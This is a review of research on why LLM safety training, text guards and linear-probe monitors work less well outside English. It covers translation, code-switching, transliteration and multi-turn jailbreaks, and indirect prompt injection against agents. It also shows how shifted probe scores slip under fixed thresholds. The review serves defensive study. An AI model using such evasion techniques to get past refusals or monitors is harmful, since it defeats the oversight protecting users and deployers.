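# Cross-lingual gaps in prompt injection defenses and internal safety monitors

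## How language models are guarded, and where language enters

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it in English, and picks up dozens of other languages too. Companies offer these models as chatbots or as agents, which can read email, open web pages and operate other software on a user's behalf. Because some people try to misuse these systems, developers train the models to decline harmful requests and add detectors for attacks.

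Most of that safety work has focused on English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the order of training. A model first learns many languages from multilingual text, then goes through safety training that covers languages other than English much less. The safe behavior it learns may not carry over to every language it can read. The result is a cross-lingual gap, in which two texts with the same meaning are treated differently because of their language.

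### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a request written so that a model gives harmful help that its training taught it to refuse. The person typing it usually intends the harm. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that translation alone can be enough to jailbreak a model, using English requests put through a public translation service. Deng and colleagues distinguish deliberate attackers from users with no bad intent, such as a Bengali speaker who asks a risky question in Bengali and receives an unsafe answer that an English speaker probably would not have received.

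Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, define prompt injection as adversarial instructions, placed in text that a model processes, that divert the model from its intended task or policy. The injection is direct when the instructions are in the user's prompt and indirect when they are in outside content, such as an email or a web page. The user is typically the victim of an indirect injection. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the week's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward a document to a stranger. The problem is that the user never asked the assistant to forward the document, which would otherwise be an ordinary task.

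Language can therefore affect the two attacks differently. To stop a jailbreak in Swahili, a safeguard has to recognize harm in a Swahili request. To stop an injection, it has to work out where an instruction came from and whether the user wanted it. Understanding Swahili may not be enough for this, because the instruction may contain nothing harmful. An unusual language might even help the defender, since a Swahili instruction stands out in an English inbox and a model with weak Swahili might fail to carry it out. These are untested guesses, but they are reason enough not to assume that a result about jailbreaks holds for injections.

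### From text to activations

When a Swahili request reaches a deployed chatbot, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Developers usually build that vocabulary from mostly English text, so Swahili words break into more pieces than English words do. GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.87 tokens per word for Swahili, compared with 1.22 for English (Somide, 2026, *The African Language Tax*).

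The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector comes to reflect the token's context as well as the token itself. These vectors are the model's activations, one for each token at each layer. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

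A Swahili request and its English translation produce partly similar activations, because a model uses some of the same internal machinery for different languages. The amount of overlap strongly affects how well a detector trained only on English activations works in other languages.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests, and largely determines whether it helps or declines. In the common method that Yong and colleagues describe, developers use human judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a newer method, "safe-completions", which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of sorting requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One reason is that a biology question can be harmless to answer in general terms but dangerous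 to answer in detail.

Under either method, the model learns from examples in particular languages. If few are in Swahili, the model has to generalize from other languages. Yong and colleagues attribute the failures they found to "mismatched generalization", an existing term for cases where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training.

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the answer alone does not show whether the model failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, designed their experiments to separate these possibilities by examining activations as well as replies. The distinction affects the remedy because, in the second case, information about the harm is already inside the model, and a detector might be able to use it.

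### Text guards and internal monitors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of monitoring at Google DeepMind, that current refusal training is not robust enough to be the only defense. Developers add further layers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes barriers along the whole chain of steps leading to severe harm, including automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

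One such layer is a text guard, a separate classifier that checks the input or output text and flags attacks or harm. It may be a small model built for the purpose or a general language model instructed to classify text. Either way, its training data and weak languages can differ from the chatbot's, so it can miss an attack in Swahili even when the chatbot handles Swahili well. For their multilingual jailbreak benchmark, *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated non-English answers back into English before scoring them because the guard they used as a judge, WildGuard, is less reliable in other languages.

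Using a second, comparably capable model to check every exchange could double the cost of a service, as Kramár and colleagues point out. An internal monitor is a detector that reads the guarded model's activations instead of its text. The model has already computed those activations, so the monitor adds very little cost. Google has put such monitors into Gemini, and Dong and colleagues cite activation-based classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

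The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe:

z = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the products and b to get the score z. With only two activations, h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Developers fit w and b on labeled examples. They usually convert z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is about 0.82 here, and adjust the weights to penalize confident mistakes most.

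Designers also have to decide where in the text to read. Dong and colleagues take the vector at the point where the assistant's turn begins, before the model has written anything. The basic probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages the scores of all tokens. In a long document, averaging can mask a short harmful passage, so they also built probes that respond to the highest-scoring token or stretch of text.

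The probe's parameters, w and b, depend on the language of the examples used to fit them. If a developer fits them on English examples, the probe learns to detect the pattern that attacks leave in English activations. The Swahili version of an attack may leave the same pattern, a weaker one, or the same pattern plus a general offset unrelated to attacks.

### Ranking and thresholds

To turn a detector's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, usually written τ, and flag every text that scores above it. A detector can reliably score attacks above harmless texts and still make bad decisions because its threshold is in the wrong place. The invented scores below illustrate this, with five attacks (the positive cases) and five harmless texts (the negative cases) in each row and the threshold fixed at 1.5.

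| | Attacks | Harmless texts | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Another language, all scores 3 lower | 2, 1, 0, −1, −3 | −2, −4, −5, −6, −7 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Another language, all scores 3 higher | 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the English row, the attack scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless text, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. The exception is the pair in which the attack scores 0 and the harmless text scores 1. Adding the same amount to every score, or subtracting it, doesn't change their order or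 the AUROC, but it changes many of the decisions made at a fixed threshold.

In the second row, a threshold of −1.5 lets the detector again catch four out of five attacks with no false alarms. But noticing the shift takes labeled examples in that language, and the system has to apply the right threshold to each text. If the detector had ranked the texts badly, no threshold would have helped. Looking only at the AUROC for each language can therefore make a monitor seem more reliable than it would be in use, while a low catch rate alone doesn't show whether the detector lacks the information or just has the wrong cutoff. Pooling the languages makes the results even harder to interpret, since the first two rows combined give an AUROC of about 0.92, lower than either language alone. Aziz and colleagues report a downward shift in real models too.

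The right threshold depends on which errors do the most harm. Kramár and colleagues choose the value that minimizes a weighted average of error rates on a validation set (examples set aside for tuning). They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives (harmless texts worded much like harmful ones) a weight of 2. The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% means roughly a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

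A threshold chosen this way suits the languages in the validation set. The same is true of the two-stage arrangement that Kramár and colleagues recommend, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones, about 8% in one configuration, to a language model. If the probe gave Swahili text low scores, it would treat some attacks as clear negatives and the language model would never check them.

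### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the attacker wants. Studies differ in what they count as a success. Yong and colleagues had people sort GPT-4's answers into those that engage with the harmful request, those that reject it and those that are unclear, and counted only the first group. The unclear group matters in languages a model handles poorly; for Hmong it held two thirds of the answers. Ifebi and colleagues discard incoherent answers, then count every remaining answer that WildGuard does not classify as a refusal. Their coherence check is based on an answer's language, characters and length, so a fluent answer that missed the point could count as a success.

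Some headline figures also assume an attacker who tries several languages and needs only one to work. On that assumption, Yong and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79% for four low-resource languages combined, compared with 53% for Zulu alone, the most effective of the four. Prompt injection has a different criterion for success: the model must carry out the injected instruction, whether or not the action looks harmful.

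### Which languages count as low-resource

Studies that cover dozens of languages usually group them into resource tiers. A low-resource language is, roughly, one with little text to train on. Deng and colleagues define the tiers by each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Aziz and colleagues use the same cutoffs, as does *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026).

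Yong and colleagues rely on an older scheme from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, who sorted the world's languages into six classes. Their classes depend on how many labeled datasets a language has in two research catalogs and how many Wikipedia pages. Class 0, with almost nothing, contains 88% of the languages they counted; class 5 contains seven languages. Ifebi and colleagues use four tiers of their own, based on the availability of training data. The same language can end up in quite different places:

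| | Yong and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | high | medium | medium | mid-low |
| Arabic | high | medium | medium | mid-high |
| Indonesian | not included | not included | high | mid-low |
| Swahili | not included | low | low | mid-low |

The same cutoffs can put a language in different categories at different times. Deng and colleagues counted Bengali as low-resource in 2023. It is medium-resource on the November 2024 figures that Yoo and colleagues use, although their paper still lists it as low-resource when describing Deng and colleagues' test set.

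The tier a language is assigned to can change a study's conclusion. With direct translations of harmful prompts, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 14.9% of the time in three low-resource languages and 11.3% in three medium-resource ones. The rate for Bengali, one of the low-resource languages, was 28.3%. If Bengali is moved to the medium tier, the averages become about 8.3% for low and 15.6% for medium, which reverses the order. For GPT-4, the same move does not change the order. Because one language can shift a three-language average this much, figures for individual languages are safer to compare across studies.

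*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 language-technology papers and found no agreed definition of "low-resource". The papers' criteria included money and politics, the availability of speakers, experts and devices, existing data and tools, and how much say a community has over the technology built for it. A language with millions of speakers, such as Quechua, can be low-resource. A language's share of the web is also only a proxy for its share of a model's training data, which developers seldom publish. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen, a model from a Chinese company, was trained on more Chinese than the web archive would suggest. Nor does web share directly measure how many safety examples a developer wrote in a language, which may be the number that matters most for refusal.

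Researchers have asked whether attacks succeed more often in languages other than English, and whether text guards and internal monitors miss more attacks in those languages. They have also asked whether any such gaps arise because the model fails to represent the danger, or because its refusals and detectors don't make use of what it represents.

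## Refusal of harmful requests translated into other languages

In 2023, translating a harmful request into Zulu was about as effective at getting GPT-4 to comply as the most popular hand-written jailbreak. Newer commercial models refuse most translated requests that have no added jailbreak prompt, in most of the languages researchers have tested, and several models refuse least often in English. Small open models still refuse translated requests less often than English ones, and so do some commercial models when an attacker adds a jailbreak prompt.

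### The 2023 results

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions in English, into twelve languages. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the instructions in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The combined rate was 79% for these four low-resource languages, 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. Outside the low-resource group, Bengali had the highest individual rate at 13%, and Italian, at 0.6%, was slightly below English. For comparison, AIM, a role-play prompt that ranked first on a jailbreak-sharing website, reached 56%.

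The answers in low-resource languages were often less useful to an attacker. They were less detailed than AIM's, and GPT-4 sometimes misread the request, for example by mistaking a hacking "script" for the script of a play.

Deng and colleagues' MultiJail benchmark contains 315 prompts, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages. A judge labeled 0.95% of GPT-4's answers to the English prompts unsafe, compared with an average of 3.6% in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource ones and 10.2% in low-resource ones.

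That is well below 79%, but the two studies got similar rates, 13.3% and 12.7%, when they tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in Bengali. The headline figures probably differ because Yong and colleagues included languages with far less text than Bengali and gave the attacker four tries. When Deng and colleagues let the attacker choose among three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate rose to 22.9%.

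Deng and colleagues also combined the translated prompts with the AIM jailbreak prompt, which they left in English. ChatGPT then gave unsafe responses to 72% of English prompts and to an average of 81% of prompts in the other nine languages. For GPT-4, the rates were 28% and 41%. The language's resource tier made little difference in this test.

One remedy is to have ChatGPT write safety examples in several languages and then fine-tune it on them. This lowered its average rate of unsafe responses to plainly translated prompts from 10.2% to about 4%, but also made it somewhat less useful. The improvement fits the view that the model had lacked safety examples in those languages.

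### Plain translation on newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models on MultiJail prompts translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated the prompts, translated them back into English, and kept only the 47 that came back closest to the original. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in Zulu (about eight answers) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Every model was safest in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few prompts, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025.

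Marx and Dunaiski conclude that developers have made translation attacks much less effective, contrasting their results with an 83.49% rate of unsafe responses for Swahili in Deng and colleagues' study. That figure can't be for plain translation, where ChatGPT averaged only about 8.3% in Swahili and Javanese. It fits the test in which Deng and colleagues added the AIM jailbreak prompt. ChatGPT's rate for plain translation into Swahili was therefore already low, so it could not have fallen far.

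*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. It tested GPT-4o on the same 520 AdvBench instructions that Yong and colleagues had given GPT-4 two years earlier. The share of harmful answers fell from 13.3% (69 answers) to 0.8% (four) in Bengali, from 3.7% to 0.2% in Arabic, and from 2.7% to 0.2% in Chinese. The two studies used different translations and judges, and because AdvBench has been public since 2023, developers may have trained on similar wording. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large drop in Bengali to the change of judge. Atil and colleagues did not test Zulu, the most effective language for attacks in 2023. The closest test is Marx and Dunaiski's, which used different Zulu prompts and found that GPT-4o's share of harmful answers stayed below 10%.

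Smaller open models, however, can give unsafe answers much more often in other languages than in English. Atil and colleagues tested models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied set. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 6% of the time in English and 54% in Bengali, and Qwen2.5-14B did so 2% of the time in English and 39.5% in Swahili. Aziz, Hanif and Koto also found that small open models refused less often in other languages.

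*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), by government AI safety institutes and partner bodies, found a smaller gap in two somewhat larger open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. People judged answers in all nine non-English languages acceptable at rates within roughly 10–15% of the English rate. Chinese and Japanese lagged behind English, as did Swahili. Protection was weakest against jailbreak and injection prompts and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property.

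The newest models in the independent studies date from late 2025, so evidence on later ones comes from their developers. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on requests that break the rules, with "minimal differences" between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The topic of the request mattered far more, since the model failed on over a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances. None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the result has little bearing on Zulu or Swahili.

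### Models that refuse least in English

In the largest test so far, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran MultiJail in its ten languages on 16 models from five companies. It tested each model at up to four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, which made 61 configurations, and sampled ten answers per prompt in each. GPT-5.2 scored the resulting 1.9 million answers, and the overall rate of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

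English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Settings of the same model behave similarly, so a count by model is more informative. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Several GPT models showed the familiar pattern, with the highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

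The DeepSeek result seems to contradict Marx and Dunaiski, who found DeepSeek-V3 safest in English. But DeepSeek's overall rate in the larger test was only about 3%, or roughly nine of 315 prompts, so its ranking of languages depends on a handful of prompts. The Grok gap is too large to explain this way.

An attack success rate mixes together the model's caution, the difficulty of the prompt and the effect of the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

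P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, just as it does for a linear probe's score. The other terms are:

- θ, the model's general tendency to answer safely
- δ, the change in that tendency for this model in this language
- β, the difficulty of answering this prompt safely in English
- γ, the extra difficulty of this language across all prompts and models
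- τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Suppose that α = 2, θ = 1 and β = −0.5. With invented values for the remaining terms, the formula gives:

| | θ + δ | β + γ + τ | α × difference | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
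| English | 1 + 0 | −0.5 + 0 + 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 95% |
| Swahili | 1 − 0.3 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 88% |
| Swahili, a prompt with its own gap | 1 − 0.3 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.8 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Swahili, a model that is safer there | 1 + 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.2 + 0 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 | 97% |

A developer would respond to a negative δ by giving that model more safety training in Swahili, while a large τ suggests checking the individual prompt and its translation. The last row shows the Grok pattern, in which a positive δ outweighs the general difficulty of the language.

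The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because a language that is hard in general looks the same as one in which every prompt has a gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and held τ close to zero for them. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts became harder and others easier. It worked poorly when half the prompts shifted in the same direction, in which case 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had shifted. The exact split between language and prompt is therefore uncertain. The finding about English is better supported, since the raw rates show it too, and when the model was refitted with each of the other nine languages as the reference, 19 to 22 configurations were still least safe in English.

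The prompt-specific term, τ, improves predictions on held-out data. When Zhang and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the AUROC was 0.94 with τ and 0.89 without it. Gaps were most common in Javanese, where 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, and in Swahili, at 34%. The other seven languages ranged from 17% to 27%. The largest gaps were mostly in physical subjects such as theft and weapons, while those for discrimination were smaller.

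Nobody has explained why some models are less safe in English. Prompts written in English may work best in English, but that should affect all companies' models alike. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on another benchmark, XSafety. Eight Grok configurations showed it only on the first benchmark, and eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety, so whether a given model is least safe in English depends partly on the prompts.

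### Attacks that add more than translation

An attacker can also mix languages within a request (code-switching), attach a jailbreak prompt, or spread the request over a conversation. Atil and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts in ten languages. One of their two methods adds text that other researchers had tuned to make GPT-4o comply. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on HarmBench for four of their six models.

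| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak added | 15.0 | 82.0 | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain request | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, jailbreak added | 0.0 | 13.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain request | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, jailbreak added | 99.5 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
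| Llama 3.1 8B, plain request | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak added | 94.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that models are safer in high-resource languages with plain requests but more vulnerable in them with jailbreaks, perhaps because a model has to be proficient in a language to follow an elaborate trick in it. This pattern fits the two open models in the table. The two commercial models are almost equally safe in all four languages with plain requests, but with jailbreaks they are far safer in English than in the other three. A test of plain translated requests would have missed this gap. The gap suggests that developers have trained their models to resist known jailbreaks mostly in English, although Atil and colleagues did not test that.

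Multi-turn conversations produce much higher rates. Marx and Dunaiski ran machine translations of 55 scripted jailbreak conversations from an existing collection on the seven models. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves with three of the models, for at most ten messages.

| | Scripted conversations | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
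| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% |

The scripted test favored English because the collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded in English. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the testers' gains in Zulu and Xhosa to better translation. But the English rate rose by 15 points without any translation, more than the rate in either of those languages, so much of the gain may come from people adapting to the model's replies. The scripted averages also appear to cover all seven models, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Individual skill mattered a great deal, with success rates among the three Zulu testers ranging from 29% to 79%. Swahili had only one tester, and the results for each model rest on only 9 to 26 conversations per language.

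Unlike with a chatbot, a harmful request to an agent succeeds only if it leads to harmful actions. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and pursues them over up to ten turns. If one plan fails, it tries another, up to ten plans in total. They used 176 prompts based on 44 harmful tasks, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu.

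They compared languages by hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that the next plan succeeds if all earlier ones failed, and the ratio divides it by the hazard for the same task in English. A ratio of 1.5 means that each new plan is about 50% more likely to succeed than in English. Of 18 comparisons (three models in six languages), 13 had a 95% confidence interval that included 1, meaning no clear difference from English. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language.

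In many of the Telugu conversations, Qwen3-Next went along with the attack but failed at the harmful task because it used its tools imperfectly. The Telugu result therefore does not mean that the model refused more. Adding standing instructions to act safely worked about equally well in all seven languages, cutting Qwen3-Next's harmful task completion by 33% to 41%.

### Translation, comprehension and judging

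Bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A garbled request may get a useless answer, which lowers the attack success rate, while a softened request may get a helpful answer to a question that is no longer harmful, which raises the rate. Zhang and colleagues found a softened request in MultiJail, where a question about hot-wiring a car became, in Bengali, a question about warming one up. The judge still labeled more than half of the answers unsafe. That one question accounts for seven of the 15 largest prompt-specific gaps in the study.

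Deng and colleagues aimed for a 97% pass rate when they checked their translations. Native speakers later reviewed 945 of these translations for Zhang and colleagues, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable or serious problems in 11%. Bad translations produced some of the most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The reviewers also looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and judged that 12 either involved something culturally foreign, such as a US Social Security number, or sounded less menacing in the other language.

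Marx and Dunaiski report a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the metric, between translation quality and jailbreak success. But the four African languages they studied rank in nearly the same order by translation quality and by amount of web text, so the correlation can't show which of the two matters.

A model that doesn't understand a request may seem to refuse it or to comply. *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs* (Tang, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2025) scored answers for relevance as well as refusal. GPT-4's refusal score fell from 0.89 in English to 0.27 in Sinhala, but its relevance score in Sinhala was only 0.14, so many of the apparent failures were useless to an attacker. Gemini 1.5 scored about 0.9 for refusal in both languages. Atil and colleagues left invalid answers out of their analysis, so some of the low rates for weaker models in Telugu may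 be due to the models not understanding the requests.

Grok might look safer outside English because it doesn't understand some of the requests. Zhang and colleagues used another model to find answers that showed a failure to understand the language, and these made up 2.2%. After they removed these answers, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. This check would miss cases where a model recognized one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest. Talokar and colleagues tested comprehension more directly by giving their agents harmless tasks, and scores were similar in all seven languages, between 70 and 79 out of 100. Incomprehension is a less likely explanation for the newest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists test scores of 94.0% to 99.2% for Claude models in Swahili, compared with 97.4% to 99.5% in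 German.

The judge that labels responses can itself create a gap in measured refusal rates. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. His classifier looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also blunt, while the others were framed as stories, history or folklore. Given these two problems and a sample of 14 requests per language, the drop is weak evidence that language itself affects refusal.

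Some refusals are hard to judge even for a judge that reads every language. Vij and colleagues note that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. In Swahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Tang and colleagues compared an automated judge with native speakers on refusals. The correlation between the two was 0.93 in Chinese and 0.55 in Sinhala for GPT-4's answers, and 0.79 and 0.21 for Llama 3's.

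GPT-5.2, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study, did better. Its agreement with two human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.96 in English, 1.0 in Swahili and 0.73 in Bengali, though with only 30 answers per language. The raters relied on Google Translate for most of the languages. Switching the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o-mini's measured unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of a few percentage points between studies that used different judges may therefore come from the judges rather than the models or the languages.

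## Mixed languages, changed scripts and repeated machine translation

Most of the tests above put a whole request into one other language, in that language's usual script. But most multilingual people mix languages, or code-switch, according to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025). People who speak Hindi and English mix them in both Latin letters and the Devanagari script, and *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) provides 376,000 labeled examples. Many Arabic speakers text in Latin letters. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) found that the chatbots it tested handled harmful requests safely in Arabic script, but that Arabic written in Latin letters could jailbreak them. Tests in standard written Arabic or Hindi can therefore miss how a model responds to what its users actually type.

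### Four ways to change the same request

The most systematic comparison is Minionese, the benchmark that Ifebi and colleagues released in July 2026. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless twin of each by replacing the harmful phrase. Human reviewers checked that the twins kept the same length and sentence structure. The team then changed every prompt in four ways, using Google Translate:

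- Plain translation puts the whole prompt into the target language.
- Code-switching translates only the words that differ between the twins and leaves the rest in English.
- Transliteration translates the prompt and then changes its script, usually to Latin letters. French and Spanish, which already use Latin letters, get a Cyrillic rendering.
- "Translationese" here means repeated machine translation: into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again.

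With 18 languages, this makes 55,440 prompts. Ifebi and colleagues ran them on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

With plain translation, attacks generally succeeded more often in lower-resource languages. The average attack success rate on Llama rose from about 8% in the top resource tier to over 70% in the bottom two, and reached 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Attacks in Swahili succeeded much more often than its tier would suggest, with rates of 95% on Aya and 96% on Qwen.

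Repeated translation usually raised the rate further in the middle tiers, from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that it changes the wording in a way that makes harm harder for the model to detect. A simpler possibility is that each round of translation can soften a request, as happened to the MultiJail question about hot-wiring a car.

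Transliteration had the largest effect on languages that don't normally use Latin letters. It raised the rate to 99% for Hindi and 97% for Chinese on Llama, and to 98% for Korean on Aya. For many languages that already use Latin letters, the reported rate fell to nearly zero. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more than resource level here.

The high rates fit that conclusion, but the low ones are hard to believe. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin letters should do little more than remove accents. Yet Qwen's rate for Yoruba fell from 75% with plain translation to 0% after the conversion. The paper describes that 0% as 38 points below the English baseline, which puts English at 38%. It also lists Russian as 48 points below the same baseline, which would make Russian's rate negative, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

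The success of code-switching depended less on the tier than that of plain translation. Even in the bottom tier, code-switching succeeded 82% of the time for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu on Llama, and 62% for both on Aya. Guaraní was lower, at 46% on Llama and 42% on Aya.

Across all four forms, refusal dropped sharply between the second and third tiers. The table shows how often each model mainly refused. The percentages match counts of language-form combinations, so 75% in the second tier is 12 of 16.

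| | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

All three models show the drop, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's training. It is less clear that the drop marks a threshold in language resources, because each tier has only four or five languages, and Indonesian, in the third tier here, counts as high-resource by its share of the web.

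### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

These rates probably overstate the danger, since any coherent answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a report by a volunteer team, tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful requests in mixed languages. The model refused 66% of them. In about 30% of cases it gave a confused answer, for example by replying in the wrong language or treating the request as a translation exercise. Only about 4% of answers were harmful. The attack success rate would therefore be 34% under the Minionese rule, but 4% under a rule that requires harmful content.

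The Minionese form of code-switching seems especially prone to this problem because it translates the words that make a request harmful. A small model that can't process the Zulu words may respond as if they meant something innocent. Without a count of answers that contain usable harmful help, the Minionese rates are better read as measures of how often models fail to refuse.

### What happens inside the models

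Ifebi and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations. For each language and layer, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the answer to separate the harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts. For the top three tiers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 or more from the early layers onward. The probes did worse in the bottom tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers.

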